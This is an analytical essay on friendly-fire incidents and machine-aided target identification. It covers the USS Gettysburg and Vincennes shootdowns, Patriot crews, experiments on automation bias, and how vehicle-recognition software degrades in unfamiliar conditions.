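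Sharing identifications between crews can make weak evidence look strong. If two crews identify aircraft independently and each is wrong 10 percent of the time, both will be wrong about the same aircraft 1 percent of the time. If the second crew adopts the first crew's label, the chance of error stays at 10 percent, but a commander sees two units in agreement. Something similar may have happened when two Patriot batteries reported the same false missile in 2003.

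### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles over the Red Sea at two US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The cruiser's crew had mistaken both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel force that was attacking ships in the area. The two airmen in the first jet ejected just before the missile hit, and rescuers later picked them up. About a minute later, the crew of the second jet saw another missile turn towards them, and the pilot switched on the afterburners. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives a detailed account of the investigation that the Navy released in December 2025.

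Gettysburg ran air defence for the carrier Truman and its escorts, and its equipment had been failing for weeks. Early in the deployment, the Navy found "significant degradation" in the system the cruiser used to work with other units, according to Business Insider. The problems affected identification, mutual tracking and weapons coordination. Link 16 dropped out repeatedly. The IFF system had intermittent faults: old replies stayed on the screen, Mode 5 replies did not appear, and some replies did not match CEC tracks. An intermittent fault can be more dangerous than a complete failure, because a crew that usually sees friendly symbols has little reason to suspect that one is missing.

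The units also had little practice together. The cruiser operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. A strike group official told investigators that an earlier two-day group exercise had been too short, so when something did not work, participants had to move on to the next item instead of trying another way (Air Force Times). Gettysburg reached the Red Sea on 18 December, three days before the group's first attack on Yemen.

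The cruiser's officers did not help plan that attack. The carrier's air wing had written an air defence plan, but it did not reach every unit and the air defence commander never fully approved it. After the jets took off, Link 16 failed for about three hours. The Houthis then responded sooner than expected with drones and cruise missiles, and the strike group reassigned some of its attack jets to defend the ships. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded Gettysburg, told investigators that this surprised him and that he had called his superiors to raise concerns.

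As the jets returned, a new watch took over in the cruiser's combat information centre, where the crew tracks and directs the fighting. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new watch did not know the IFF system was faulty. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The early-warning aircraft overhead also had radar trouble. Some radio messages went unacknowledged, and the watch believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The two Super Hornets appeared on the watch's screens as "unknown".

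The belief that everyone had landed may have done as much harm as the missing labels. Once a crew thinks that no friendly aircraft are left in the air, a missing IFF reply becomes stronger evidence of an enemy, and almost any unknown object flying towards the ships looks hostile, including a friendly aircraft that has to fly towards them to land on a carrier.

At 11:25 pm Greenwich time, the strike group's lawyer noticed the blue symbol for a friendly on a track the group had taken for a cruise missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The blue symbol suggests that the correct identity was available somewhere on the network at about the time the cruiser was firing.

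Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the investigation found the admiral commanding the strike group should have prevented the shot at the second jet. That standard is demanding because the cruiser Gettysburg fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26. The rest of the five minutes is harder to excuse. The crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

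### The captain and the software

The investigators concluded that Hodges was wrong to fire, given all the information available to him. They accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had limited his options. They also found that he understood the situation poorly and that his team could not help him regain a clear picture of it. He left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved him, but The Washington Times notes that he had served a standard two-year tour, so his departure does not prove he was punished. The Navy blacked out names and penalties in the published report.

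According to TWZ, a senior officer told reporters that the problem with how IFF worked with other systems was "not just a cruiser issue" and affected the fleet. The Navy has spent more than $55 million since the shootdown to correct faults in Aegis, the cruiser's air defence system. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), however, attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, a crew that did not step in to correct the mistake, and poor cohesion across the group. It does not mention IFF, Link 16 or Aegis.

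Both sets of findings are convincing. The jets were labelled "unknown", not hostile, and several other clues pointed to friendly aircraft, so a more cautious captain might have checked with the carrier first. More than 30 American warships fought around the Red Sea, and no other is reported to have shot down a friendly aircraft. Since the IFF problem affected the whole fleet, it was probably not enough by itself to cause a shootdown. But with working IFF and data links, the watch would probably have seen two friendly symbols, and Hodges would have had no reason to consider firing. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had failed to assess the combined effect of the equipment problems and the lack of practice.

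### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, another American Aegis cruiser, USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The victims were civilians, so the shootdown was an unintended engagement but not friendly fire. It is still a useful comparison because the ship's computer recorded what its radar detected and which buttons the crew pressed.

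The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian F-14 fighters also used. The airliner sent only a civilian identification code, but an operator on the cruiser left the IFF equipment pointing at the airfield area for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Investigators thought the equipment had picked up a military code from another aircraft on the ground. The crew labelled the airliner an F-14. Captain Will Rogers had three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

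Air traffic controllers knew what the aircraft was, but American warships had few radios that could reach them. The task force commander had the authority to stop the shot, but he agreed to it. He had no live data link, so he could not check what the Vincennes was reporting.

In the last minute, several crew members believed the aircraft was descending towards them, as an attacker might. The recorded data show that it climbed throughout its flight. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) could not satisfactorily explain the difference.

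Dotterway found a possible explanation in the track numbers. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft but gave it a number from the wrong block. Sides then briefly dropped off the link, and when it returned it reported the aircraft as 4131. The computer on the Vincennes correctly matched the two tracks, adopted 4131 and released 4474 for reuse without alerting anyone. Meanwhile, an American destroyer outside the Gulf had given 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft, and a British ship brought that track into the Vincennes's network when it joined.

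| Time | Airliner's height (feet) | Airliner's number | Aircraft using 4474 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 900 | 4474 | The airliner |
| 10:19 | 4,000 | 4131 | None on the cruiser's network |
| 10:22 | 10,000 | 4131 | An A-6 about 110 nautical miles away |
| 10:24 | 13,500 | 4131 | The A-6 |

When the airliner was about 20 nautical miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" By his account, an operator typed in the number and got the data for the A-6, which was descending.

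### A misread display or a poor one

By one account, the crew misread a correct display. Fogarty, the rear admiral who led the investigation, consulted medical experts on combat stress. They thought that one crew member had unconsciously distorted the data to fit an expected attack, a process they called "scenario fulfilment". Fogarty's report also raises the possibility that the same crew member read out falling ranges, which others took for falling heights. Three others on the watch supported the report of a descent, but it is unclear whether they reached that conclusion independently.

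The competing explanation is that the interface was at fault. The large screens did not show altitude, so to learn whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to read its altitude on a smaller display, remember it and compare it with a later reading. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s, had argued for an indicator showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, but the designers did not include one. *Machine Failing* traces this omission to a development process that gave the Navy's operators little say until the design was nearly fixed. The designers also chose to have the system change track numbers without alerting operators.

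The evidence for the track-number explanation is good but incomplete. The cruiser's own recording shows that someone at a fire-control console looked up 4474 at 10:22, for five seconds. The console displayed data for an aircraft at 11,900 feet, flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots, close to the A-6's speed and well above the airliner's maximum of about 385 knots. But the same read-out gave a range of 110 nautical miles, which should have made it obvious that this was a different aircraft. There was no recording of what the crew said to one another, and Dotterway relied partly on interviews with Rogers, who had an interest in an explanation that did not blame his crew.

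Fogarty's team had another explanation for one of the low altitudes the crew remembered. A supervisor recalled 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea. The supervisor could have confused a memory from after the shot with one from before it.

The two accounts can be reconciled, because a system can meet its specification and still be hard to use correctly when operators have only a few minutes to decide. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in his endorsement of the report that Aegis had "performed as designed", but he also recommended displaying "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens and doing further work to make the displays suitable for rapid decisions. Whatever caused the false reports, an arrow beside the track would have shown at a glance that they were wrong.

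The arrow might not have saved the airliner. The chairman thought the altitude reports were unlikely to have been decisive, because they began only 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire. By then, the aircraft had not answered any warnings and was still flying towards the ship. The chairman was defending his own service's conduct and placed most of the blame on Iran, but the timing supports him on this point. The aircraft had been wrongly labelled an F-14 for much longer, which probably made a report of a descent easier to believe.

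### More partners, more connections

In Dotterway's reconstruction of the Vincennes case, the problem could arise without any machine malfunctioning. The computers matched the tracks correctly and reused a free number as their rules allowed. But a frigate used the wrong numbers, a second group of ships had a track of its own, and an operator did not know that the number had changed. Because the problem came from this combination, a test of any one ship could have missed it.

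A force with n types of unit has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of types that may need to exchange information, so four types make six pairs and ten make 45. Suppose each pair exchanges identities correctly 99 percent of the time and failures are independent. All six pairs would then work at once 94 percent of the time, but all 45 would do so only 64 percent of the time. A common standard such as Link 16 reduces the problem because each maker can build to one set of rules instead of adapting to every partner. But two makers can still implement the same rules differently, and crews can break them, as the crew of the Sides did.

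Allies and drones add to the connections that a shared picture depends on. In February 2024, the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at an American drone over the Red Sea after the ship's crew failed to identify it. Both missed because of an unspecified "technical error", according to The Maritime Executive's *USS Gettysburg Shoots Down F/A-18 Fighter in Friendly Fire Incident*. Business Insider identifies the drone as an MQ-9 Reaper and attributes the misses to a malfunction in the ship's radar. A drone has no crew on board to notice an incoming missile and call for a cease-fire, so its remote operator or another unit has to give the warning.

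The loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 may have been another such case. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that the suspected Kuwaiti pilot may have been responding to air activity that possibly involved Iranian drones. If so, the pilot had to distinguish an ally's jets from drones in the middle of an attack. But no published evidence shows whether the Kuwaiti and American aircraft were exchanging tracks, so it is too early to blame a data link.

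These lessons should carry over well to machine learning systems, which also have to get data from somewhere and send their conclusions to someone. On the Gettysburg, a recognition model with a camera pointed at the jets might have helped, since a camera image does not depend on IFF or Link 16. A model that used the ship's existing tracks would have lacked the same replies as the crew. If its developers had trained it on data from working networks, it might also have treated a missing reply as stronger evidence of an enemy than it was.

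Updates can cause trouble even when each model improves. Suppose a drone's software reports vehicles as hostile with 90 percent confidence, and 95 in 100 such reports were correct in tests. A missile battery's developers use this result to set its rules for accepting reports. A new version of the drone's software recognises more vehicles but is overconfident, so only 70 in 100 of its 90-percent reports are correct. The battery's software has not changed and still passes its own tests, but 30 percent of the reports it accepts at this level are now false, up from 5 percent.

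## Whether human operators catch the machine's mistakes

If a missile battery accepts a false report, an operator who notices the error can still stop it from firing. Operators do catch mistakes, but in experiments and in combat they have also approved bad recommendations and overruled good ones.

### Supervising instead of operating

An operator who identifies aircraft by hand checks each track's speed, height and IFF reply before labeling it. Once software assigns the labels, the operator watches the screen and steps in when a label is wrong. Hawley wrote in 2007 that Patriot crews had become supervisors in this way over 25 years, while their training, staffing and procedures had not kept up. Major General Michael Vane, the commander of Fort Bliss, asked for Hawley's study after the 2003 shootdowns. He was worried about a "lack of vigilance" among operators and their "absolute trust in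 automation".

Attention tends to fade when the software is nearly always right. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tested its Autopilot driver-assistance software and admitted in an email that he had missed exits while absorbed in emails and calls. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes this case in its study of how people come to rely too much on machines. A missile crew has stricter discipline than a driver using a phone, but it may see the software's labels prove correct for weeks before a wrong one appears.

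Operators' skills also fade without practice. In 2009 ice on an Air France airliner caused inconsistent speed readings over the Atlantic, the autopilot switched off, and the crew stalled the aircraft, which crashed. The accident raised concerns that automation had left pilots with too little practice at difficult flying. An operator who rarely identifies a track unaided has the same problem, because the software handles the routine cases and leaves the unusual ones to someone out of practice. Hawley calls this the "Catch-22 of human supervisory control", a phrase he takes from the psychologist James Reason.

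The operator mostly sees information that the software has already filtered, and may have only seconds to look for other evidence, such as by checking a camera image or calling headquarters. According to Hawley, the Army assumed that Patriot's operators could make up for the software's known classification errors, but never tested whether they could.

Newer decision aids can make human checking even harder. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe the Maven Smart System, which American forces use to find and identify targets. With Maven, 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the Iraq war. If some of those 2,000 were checking one another's work, the 20 have fewer colleagues to catch what they miss. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate,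 critics warn*, reported that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

### Overtrust and undertrust

Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system as much as its reliability warrants in the situation. Overtrust means relying on it more than that, and undertrust means relying on it less. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* takes this distinction from the researchers Lee and See. Automation bias is a common form of overtrust in which people accept a machine's output without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. They may act on a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission).

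Both overtrust and undertrust can lead soldiers to shoot at their own side:

| What the machine reports | If the operator accepts it | If the operator rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy, correctly | The crew stops the enemy | The enemy gets through |
| An enemy, but it is a friend | **Friendly fire** | The friend survives |
| A friend, correctly | The friend survives | **Friendly fire** |
| A friend, but it is an enemy | The enemy gets through | The crew stops the enemy |

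Trusting the machine too much or too little can lead a crew to fire on its own side or to let through an enemy, who may then kill friendly soldiers. Undertrust often has an understandable cause. For example, the Gettysburg's screens sometimes kept showing old IFF replies, and a crew that has seen this may discount a real reply.

Operators need to know when the software tends to fail as well as how often. Software that labels 99 percent of all aircraft correctly may still be wrong about most of those with a dead transponder, so a single reliability figure is a poor guide to how much to trust it.

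### Experiments with identification aids

In early experiments reported in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) asked participants whether photographs of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, and gave them an automated aid that made mistakes. Participants expected the aid to be good, but after seeing its errors they distrusted even a reliable aid unless the experimenters explained why it might err. The explanation also raised trust in the aid even when that trust was unwarranted.

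*Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) describes a simulation in which 24 participants decided whether to shoot, with and without an identification aid. The aid worked like IFF for infantry and reported anyone without a working transponder as "unknown". The experimenters varied its reliability and told half of the participants how reliable it was. Those who were told adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately.

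That result concerns the participants' threshold for shooting and does not show that telling soldiers the reliability always reduces shots at friends. Suppose a soldier considers killing a friend three times as bad as letting an enemy go. By the formula given earlier, the soldier should fire only if the target is more than 75 percent likely to be an enemy. If 60 percent of "unknown" targets are enemies, the soldier should hold fire, and knowing the figure protects friends. If 80 percent are enemies, the soldier should fire, and a cautious soldier may shoot more friends after learning the figure.

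In *Beyond Identity*, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) showed the aid's reliability on the display itself. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when a single symbol showed both the target's identity and the aid's reliability than when the two were shown separately. This seems useful for soldiers with little time to look up a number elsewhere on the screen.

Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, studied people using an aid that marked possible mines in sonar images. They varied how often the aid gave false alarms and told only some participants the rate. Those participants kept a steadier threshold for calling something a mine, but they did not become better at telling mines from other objects.

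### Nine thousand adults and 236 cadets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. They did five practice rounds, then ten rounds in which some of these features were partly or wholly hidden and they had either 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

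In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer; in the rest they received none. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. With an AI adviser, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and how much they had used it. Using a statistical model, Horowitz and Kahn estimated the rate at 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. They attribute the higher rate in the middle group to overconfidence, since people with a little knowledge of a technology may trust it without knowing its limits.

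But changing an answer is not always a mistake, because about half of the advice was right. The task was also very hard for the participants, who averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is close to guessing has a good reason to follow an adviser that seems well tested. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much people rely on AI than of how much of that reliance is mistaken.

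The follow-up study analyzed correct and incorrect AI advice separately. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent, counting trials where the advice was correct. In a model limited to trials with wrong advice, the figures were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

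Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the difference, but they do not claim proof. The cadets got 77 percent of practice rounds right, against 52 percent for the civilians, and took the test three years later, when more people had used AI. The analysis adjusts for practice scores and AI background, but it cannot separate the effect of West Point from that of the later date. The cadets were also volunteers, and 45 percent of those invited took part.

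Both groups appeared to reject correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. That would be serious undertrust, but the figure is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues write that they looked at advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, and they report a total of 516 trials. But 236 cadets each played five easy rounds, and AI advice appeared in 44 percent of those rounds, which gives about 519 trials with advice of any kind. The reported total therefore seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet, who kept the same answer without rejecting anything.

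The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. The cadets' response was sensible given what they knew, but the assurance was false, because the adviser was still wrong about half the time. A crew that trusts a weapon because of a misleading test report is in the same position.

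### Workload, fatigue and bad advice

Asking crews how much they trust their equipment may be a poor way to detect automation bias. A 2026 study by the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory (USAARL) found that aviators' stated trust did not predict how they used automation. A higher mental workload made them more likely to comply with it. If the same is true of air defence crews, they will check the machine's output least during a heavy attack, when friendly aircraft may be returning through the same airspace as the missiles.

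*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports a 2025 experiment in which software marked possible undersea threats. The cues did not help alert participants detect or classify threats, but detection with the cues held steady as participants tired. Tired participants also became more confident in their false alarms. A confident operator has less reason to ask for a second opinion, so this could be dangerous on a night shift even if the number of errors stays the same.

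Wrong advice can do more harm than no advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two experiments in which participants identified targets in a simulation and then heard random advice from a robot. Following it reduced their accuracy by about 20 percent. But they were less willing to reverse an identification of a civilian ally than one of an enemy. If soldiers share this caution, an operator who has recognised a friend may resist a machine's advice that the target is hostile. The caution would offer less protection to a pilot whom the operator has only seen as a hostile symbol.

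AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a medical experiment that gives a sense of how large the harm can be. In it, 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses rated how worried they were about patients in ten past intensive care cases. With the most accurate AI predictions, they were 53 to 67 percent better at telling emergencies from other cases than they were without AI. With the most misleading ones, they were 96 to 120 percent worse. A 100 percent loss means they could no longer tell the two apart, and a larger loss means they worried more about patients who weren't emergencies than about those who were. The researchers chose cases to include both very good and very bad predictions, so the results don't show how often such harm occurs in hospitals.

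Showing people more of how an aid works may help. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), greater transparency helped participants use an automated adviser more accurately, but feedback meant to calibrate their trust had no benefit.

### Why these are not combat error rates

An experiment has to include enough machine errors to measure how often people miss them. The 236 cadets made 2,360 identifications, so an adviser that was wrong once in 1,000 times would have made only two or three errors in the whole study. Experimenters therefore use unreliable aids, which probably changes the result. Lyell and Coiera's review of earlier research, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found more automation bias with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

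A more accurate aid can be safer even if people supervise it badly. Suppose one aid is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and its user catches seven of the errors, so three get through. Another is wrong in one case out of 100, and its user, who has grown used to agreeing with it, catches only a fifth of its errors, so an average of 0.8 get through per 100 cases.

Participants in the aircraft experiments had to look at the aircraft and commit to an answer before they received any advice, whereas Patriot crews in 2003 saw the computer's label from the start. Participants therefore made an independent check that many real crews never make, which is another reason to think the experiments understate automation bias in the field. The experiments also could not measure errors of omission, such as a crew overlooking an approaching drone because no alert drew their attention to it.

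Other differences between the experiments and combat may help soldiers catch more mistakes. Nobody's life depended on the answers in the experiments, and soldiers may check more carefully when someone on their own side could die. They may also know the local flight schedule or be able to ask a colleague. The experiments give good evidence that wrong advice misleads people and that the way an aid is described changes how much people rely on it. They cannot show how many friendly aircraft a particular crew would save, or whether a force with an AI-enabled system would lose fewer people than one without it.

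### Patriot and Aegis

An armed force can also influence automation bias by deciding how many people watch the screens, how to train them and which mode they normally use. Writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Kahn and colleagues compared the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. The two systems can identify tracks and fire without human input in very similar ways, but the services used them differently:

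| | Army Patriot in 2003 | Navy Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| **Most automatic mode** | Fires at threats that meet set criteria unless a human stops it | Fires at threats that meet set criteria unless a human stops it |
| **Doctrine** | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Favoured decisions by the crew |
| **Staffing** | Two people in the battery's control van | Several qualified officers and sailors |
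| **Training** | Emphasised routine drills | Warned that equipment could fail |
| **Aircraft shot down by mistake** | A British Tornado and an American F/A-18, 2003 | An Iranian airliner, 1988; an American F/A-18, 2024 |

The Army's own board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training. Human approval apparently did not save the Tornado, and Kahn and colleagues reasonably conclude that a human in the loop does not by itself prevent accidents.

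Favouring human decisions did not make Aegis safe either. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and advised crews to send aircraft to look at a contact that did not reply. But it added that if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Sending aircraft to look is sensible, but the second instruction treats the lack of a correct reply as proof of hostility when a crew has no time to check.

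The USS Vincennes case is good evidence that people can misread correct data under stress. The Aegis computer's data showed the civilian airliner climbing, but the crew labeled it an F-14. The case is weaker evidence that the crew disregarded a correct identification of the airliner by Aegis, so Kahn and colleagues go too far in presenting it that way.

Their comparison appeared in November 2024, a month before the Gettysburg's captain chose to fire on two "unknown" jets. Both services have killed or endangered their own side's aircrews, although Army crews tended to trust the machine and Navy crews tended to trust their own judgment.

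This does not prove that the two approaches are equally dangerous, because a ship's captain and a battery in the desert face different threats, and nobody has published how many friendly flights passed each system safely. The Army seems to have thought the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser worth copying, and after 2003 it tested a similar, larger command post for Patriot battalions. Hawley reports that the Army had recognised that two people in a van were no longer enough. But adding people helps only if they have the skill and information to disagree with the machine, and the test unit's training fell short of its goals. The Army's evaluators concluded that operators of the upgraded system needed more than the existing training standard provided.

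### The case for human judgement

In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading an Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Intercepted radio messages indicated that enemy fighters were tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong place. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos uses the incident to argue that machines should inform decisions to kill but not make them.

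He accepts that AI might have helped that day by combining sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. But by his own account, all his inputs agreed, so software that analysed only those inputs would probably have reached the same conclusion with great confidence. To help, it would have needed other data, such as the positions of nearby Rangers. The snipers and machine-gunners may also have been less independent than they seemed, since people who expect an approaching enemy are more likely to see one.

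Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over the open ocean, where there is less clutter, but not in close ground combat. There, a soldier has to judge intentions and social cues, such as whether a figure in a window is hanging out washing or preparing to shoot. This is a good argument against letting software decide alone in a crowded street. It is a weaker reason to trust automation in the air, because the best documented friendly-fire deaths from automated weapons happened there, and being able to detect an aircraft easily in open sky is not enough to tell whose it is.

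The main argument for giving machines a larger role is people's own record of friendly fire, which was common long before automated weapons existed. Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who perceives the world accurately and reasons well. Ramos's platoon was well trained and had persistent air support, and it still shot its own men. In a reply to Heller, Bo objects to setting humans against autonomous weapons at all, and disputes the claim that the weapons will be far more accurate. Her doubt is reasonable, because a test's average error rate is a poor guide to the unusual cases in which both people and machines fail.

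A person and a machine working together do not always perform as well as the better of the two would alone. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes five earlier experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same face. A simulated recognition system improved their performance when it was more than 90.5 percent accurate, but the people and the system together did worse than the system alone. The participants overturned correct answers and failed to correct wrong ones. Face matching differs from combat, but these experiments, unlike the aircraft experiments, compared the team with the machine working alone.

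The value of a human veto depends on how often the operator rejects good recommendations as well as bad ones. Suppose a weapon recommends 100 shots, 95 at enemies and five at friends. An operator who rejects 80 percent of the bad recommendations and 10 percent of the good ones saves four friends but lets nine or ten enemies escape. The veto is worthwhile if losing a friend is more than about 2.4 times as bad as letting an enemy escape. An operator who rejects only 20 percent of the bad recommendations saves one friend for the same number of escaped enemies, so losing a friend would have to be more than 9.5 times as bad. If the enemy targets are missiles that could each kill dozens of people, even the better operator's vetoes might cause more deaths than they prevent.

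An aid that can only confirm friends, and so stop a shot, is easier to justify, because it gives a tired platoon leader new information without choosing a target. But its benefit also depends on how soldiers respond to it. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) cites road-safety research in which drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and followed other cars more closely. Soldiers who expect a device to warn them about friends might likewise fire sooner at anyone it does not recognise, including a friend whose transponder has failed.

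## How recognition software fails against an enemy and in new surroundings

In the aircraft experiments, researchers chose at random which AI advice would be wrong, but real recognition software makes mistakes in clusters. A model may recognise nearly every tank on a training ground and then misread a whole column after snowfall, because the snow changes every picture in a similar way. Operators who have watched the model work for weeks get little warning, and on some newer drones no operator sees the picture.

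### From image to score

Software receives an image as a grid of numbers, usually one per pixel for a thermal camera and three (red, green and blue) for a colour one. A detector is a model that finds objects in this grid. It passes the numbers through many layers of arithmetic. The early layers typically respond to edges and corners, and the later ones to larger shapes such as a wheel or a turret. The detector then outputs a list of boxes around possible objects, each with a raw score for every class the developers defined, such as "tank", "truck" or "car".

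A common last step, called softmax, turns the raw scores into shares that add up to 1. If zᵢ is the raw score for class i, its share is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

If a box has raw scores of 4 for "tank", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "car", the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the share for "tank" is 54.6 / 58.3, or 0.94. The screen shows a box, the word "tank" and a confidence of 94 percent. The software drops any box whose confidence is below a set threshold.

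This formula doesn't measure whether the object resembles anything in the training data. The shares add up to 1 whatever the picture shows. If "friendly" and "enemy" are the only classes, a farmer's tractor has to get one of those labels, and if its raw score for "enemy" is 3 points higher than its score for "friendly", the software will label it an enemy with 95 percent confidence. Developers can add a class for "none of these", but they then need examples of it, and nobody can photograph everything that might turn up on a battlefield. Other detectors score each class separately, which allows all the scores to be low, but an unfamiliar object can still get a high one.

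Developers can check the scores against results. If about 90 of every 100 detections with a score of 0.9 are correct, the scores are calibrated, but only for images like those in the check. Suppose a model gives the label "enemy", with a score of 0.9, to 90 percent of enemy vehicles and 10 percent of friendly ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, 90 percent of these labels are correct. On a road with 950 friendly vehicles and 50 enemy ones, the model labels 45 enemy vehicles correctly and 95 friendly ones wrongly. The score is still 0.9, but only 32 percent of the labels are correct, even though the vehicles look the same as those in the test. If mud and improvised armour also raise the error rate for friendly vehicles to 30 percent, the share of correct labels falls to 14 percent.

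Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, wanted to keep only the reliable boxes that a detector drew around cars in aerial photographs. They found it hard to set a confidence threshold because the right one can differ between datasets, so they had to train a second model to sort the boxes with middling scores. A soldier who learns on one front to trust any detection scored above 0.8 may be wrong to do so on the next.

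### Measured drops in performance

The clearest recent figures come from *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a study from TNO, a Dutch research organisation. The team trained detectors on three datasets to find vehicles in infrared drone images, then tested them on two others. One of these, Kust4K, looked much like the training images. The other, VTUAV, came from drones flying at only 5 to 20 metres, while most of the training images were taken from 80 metres or higher.

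The researchers also tried to remedy this by using image-generating software to turn ordinary colour photographs from the new datasets into artificial infrared images, which they added to the training data. The table shows the results as mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises as a detector finds more vehicles and falls as it raises more false alarms.

| Test images | Trained only on infrared images from elsewhere | With artificial infrared images of the new setting |
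|---|---|---|
| **Kust4K (similar to the training images)** | 50.8 | 60.1 |
| **VTUAV (very different)** | 25.6 | 38.4 |

The score on the unfamiliar images was half the score on the similar ones, even though vehicles look larger from low altitude and a person would probably find them easier to spot. That comparison alone doesn't prove that unfamiliarity was the cause, since one set of images may be harder. The second column is better evidence because the VTUAV test images stayed the same, and the score rose by half after the researchers added artificial versions of about 1,000 training images to a collection of more than 20,000. Real infrared images from the new setting worked better still.

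Fang and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University, Florida State University and the US Army's research laboratory, also found that detectors trained on aerial photographs of one place did worse in another, where roads, vehicles, light and camera angles differed. Artificial images of the new region improved the detectors' average precision by 4 to 23 percent, depending on the test.

Mine detection has the same weakness, and a missed mine can kill the soldiers who rely on the search. *SULAND v2* (2026), a benchmark for detecting surface landmines with drones and ground robots, lists soil, vegetation, shadows, slope and season among the conditions that can differ from the training data. Few earlier studies had tested their detectors under such changes.

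None of this research measured how often software mistakes friendly vehicles for enemy ones, the error that matters most for friendly fire. Eker and colleagues merged all types of vehicle into one class, so their detectors had to find vehicles but not identify whose they were. Identifying whose they are is harder because the differences are smaller. In the photographs that Fang and colleagues used, each pixel covers 12.5 centimetres, so a car 4.5 metres long is 36 pixels long and a recognition panel one metre wide is eight pixels wide.

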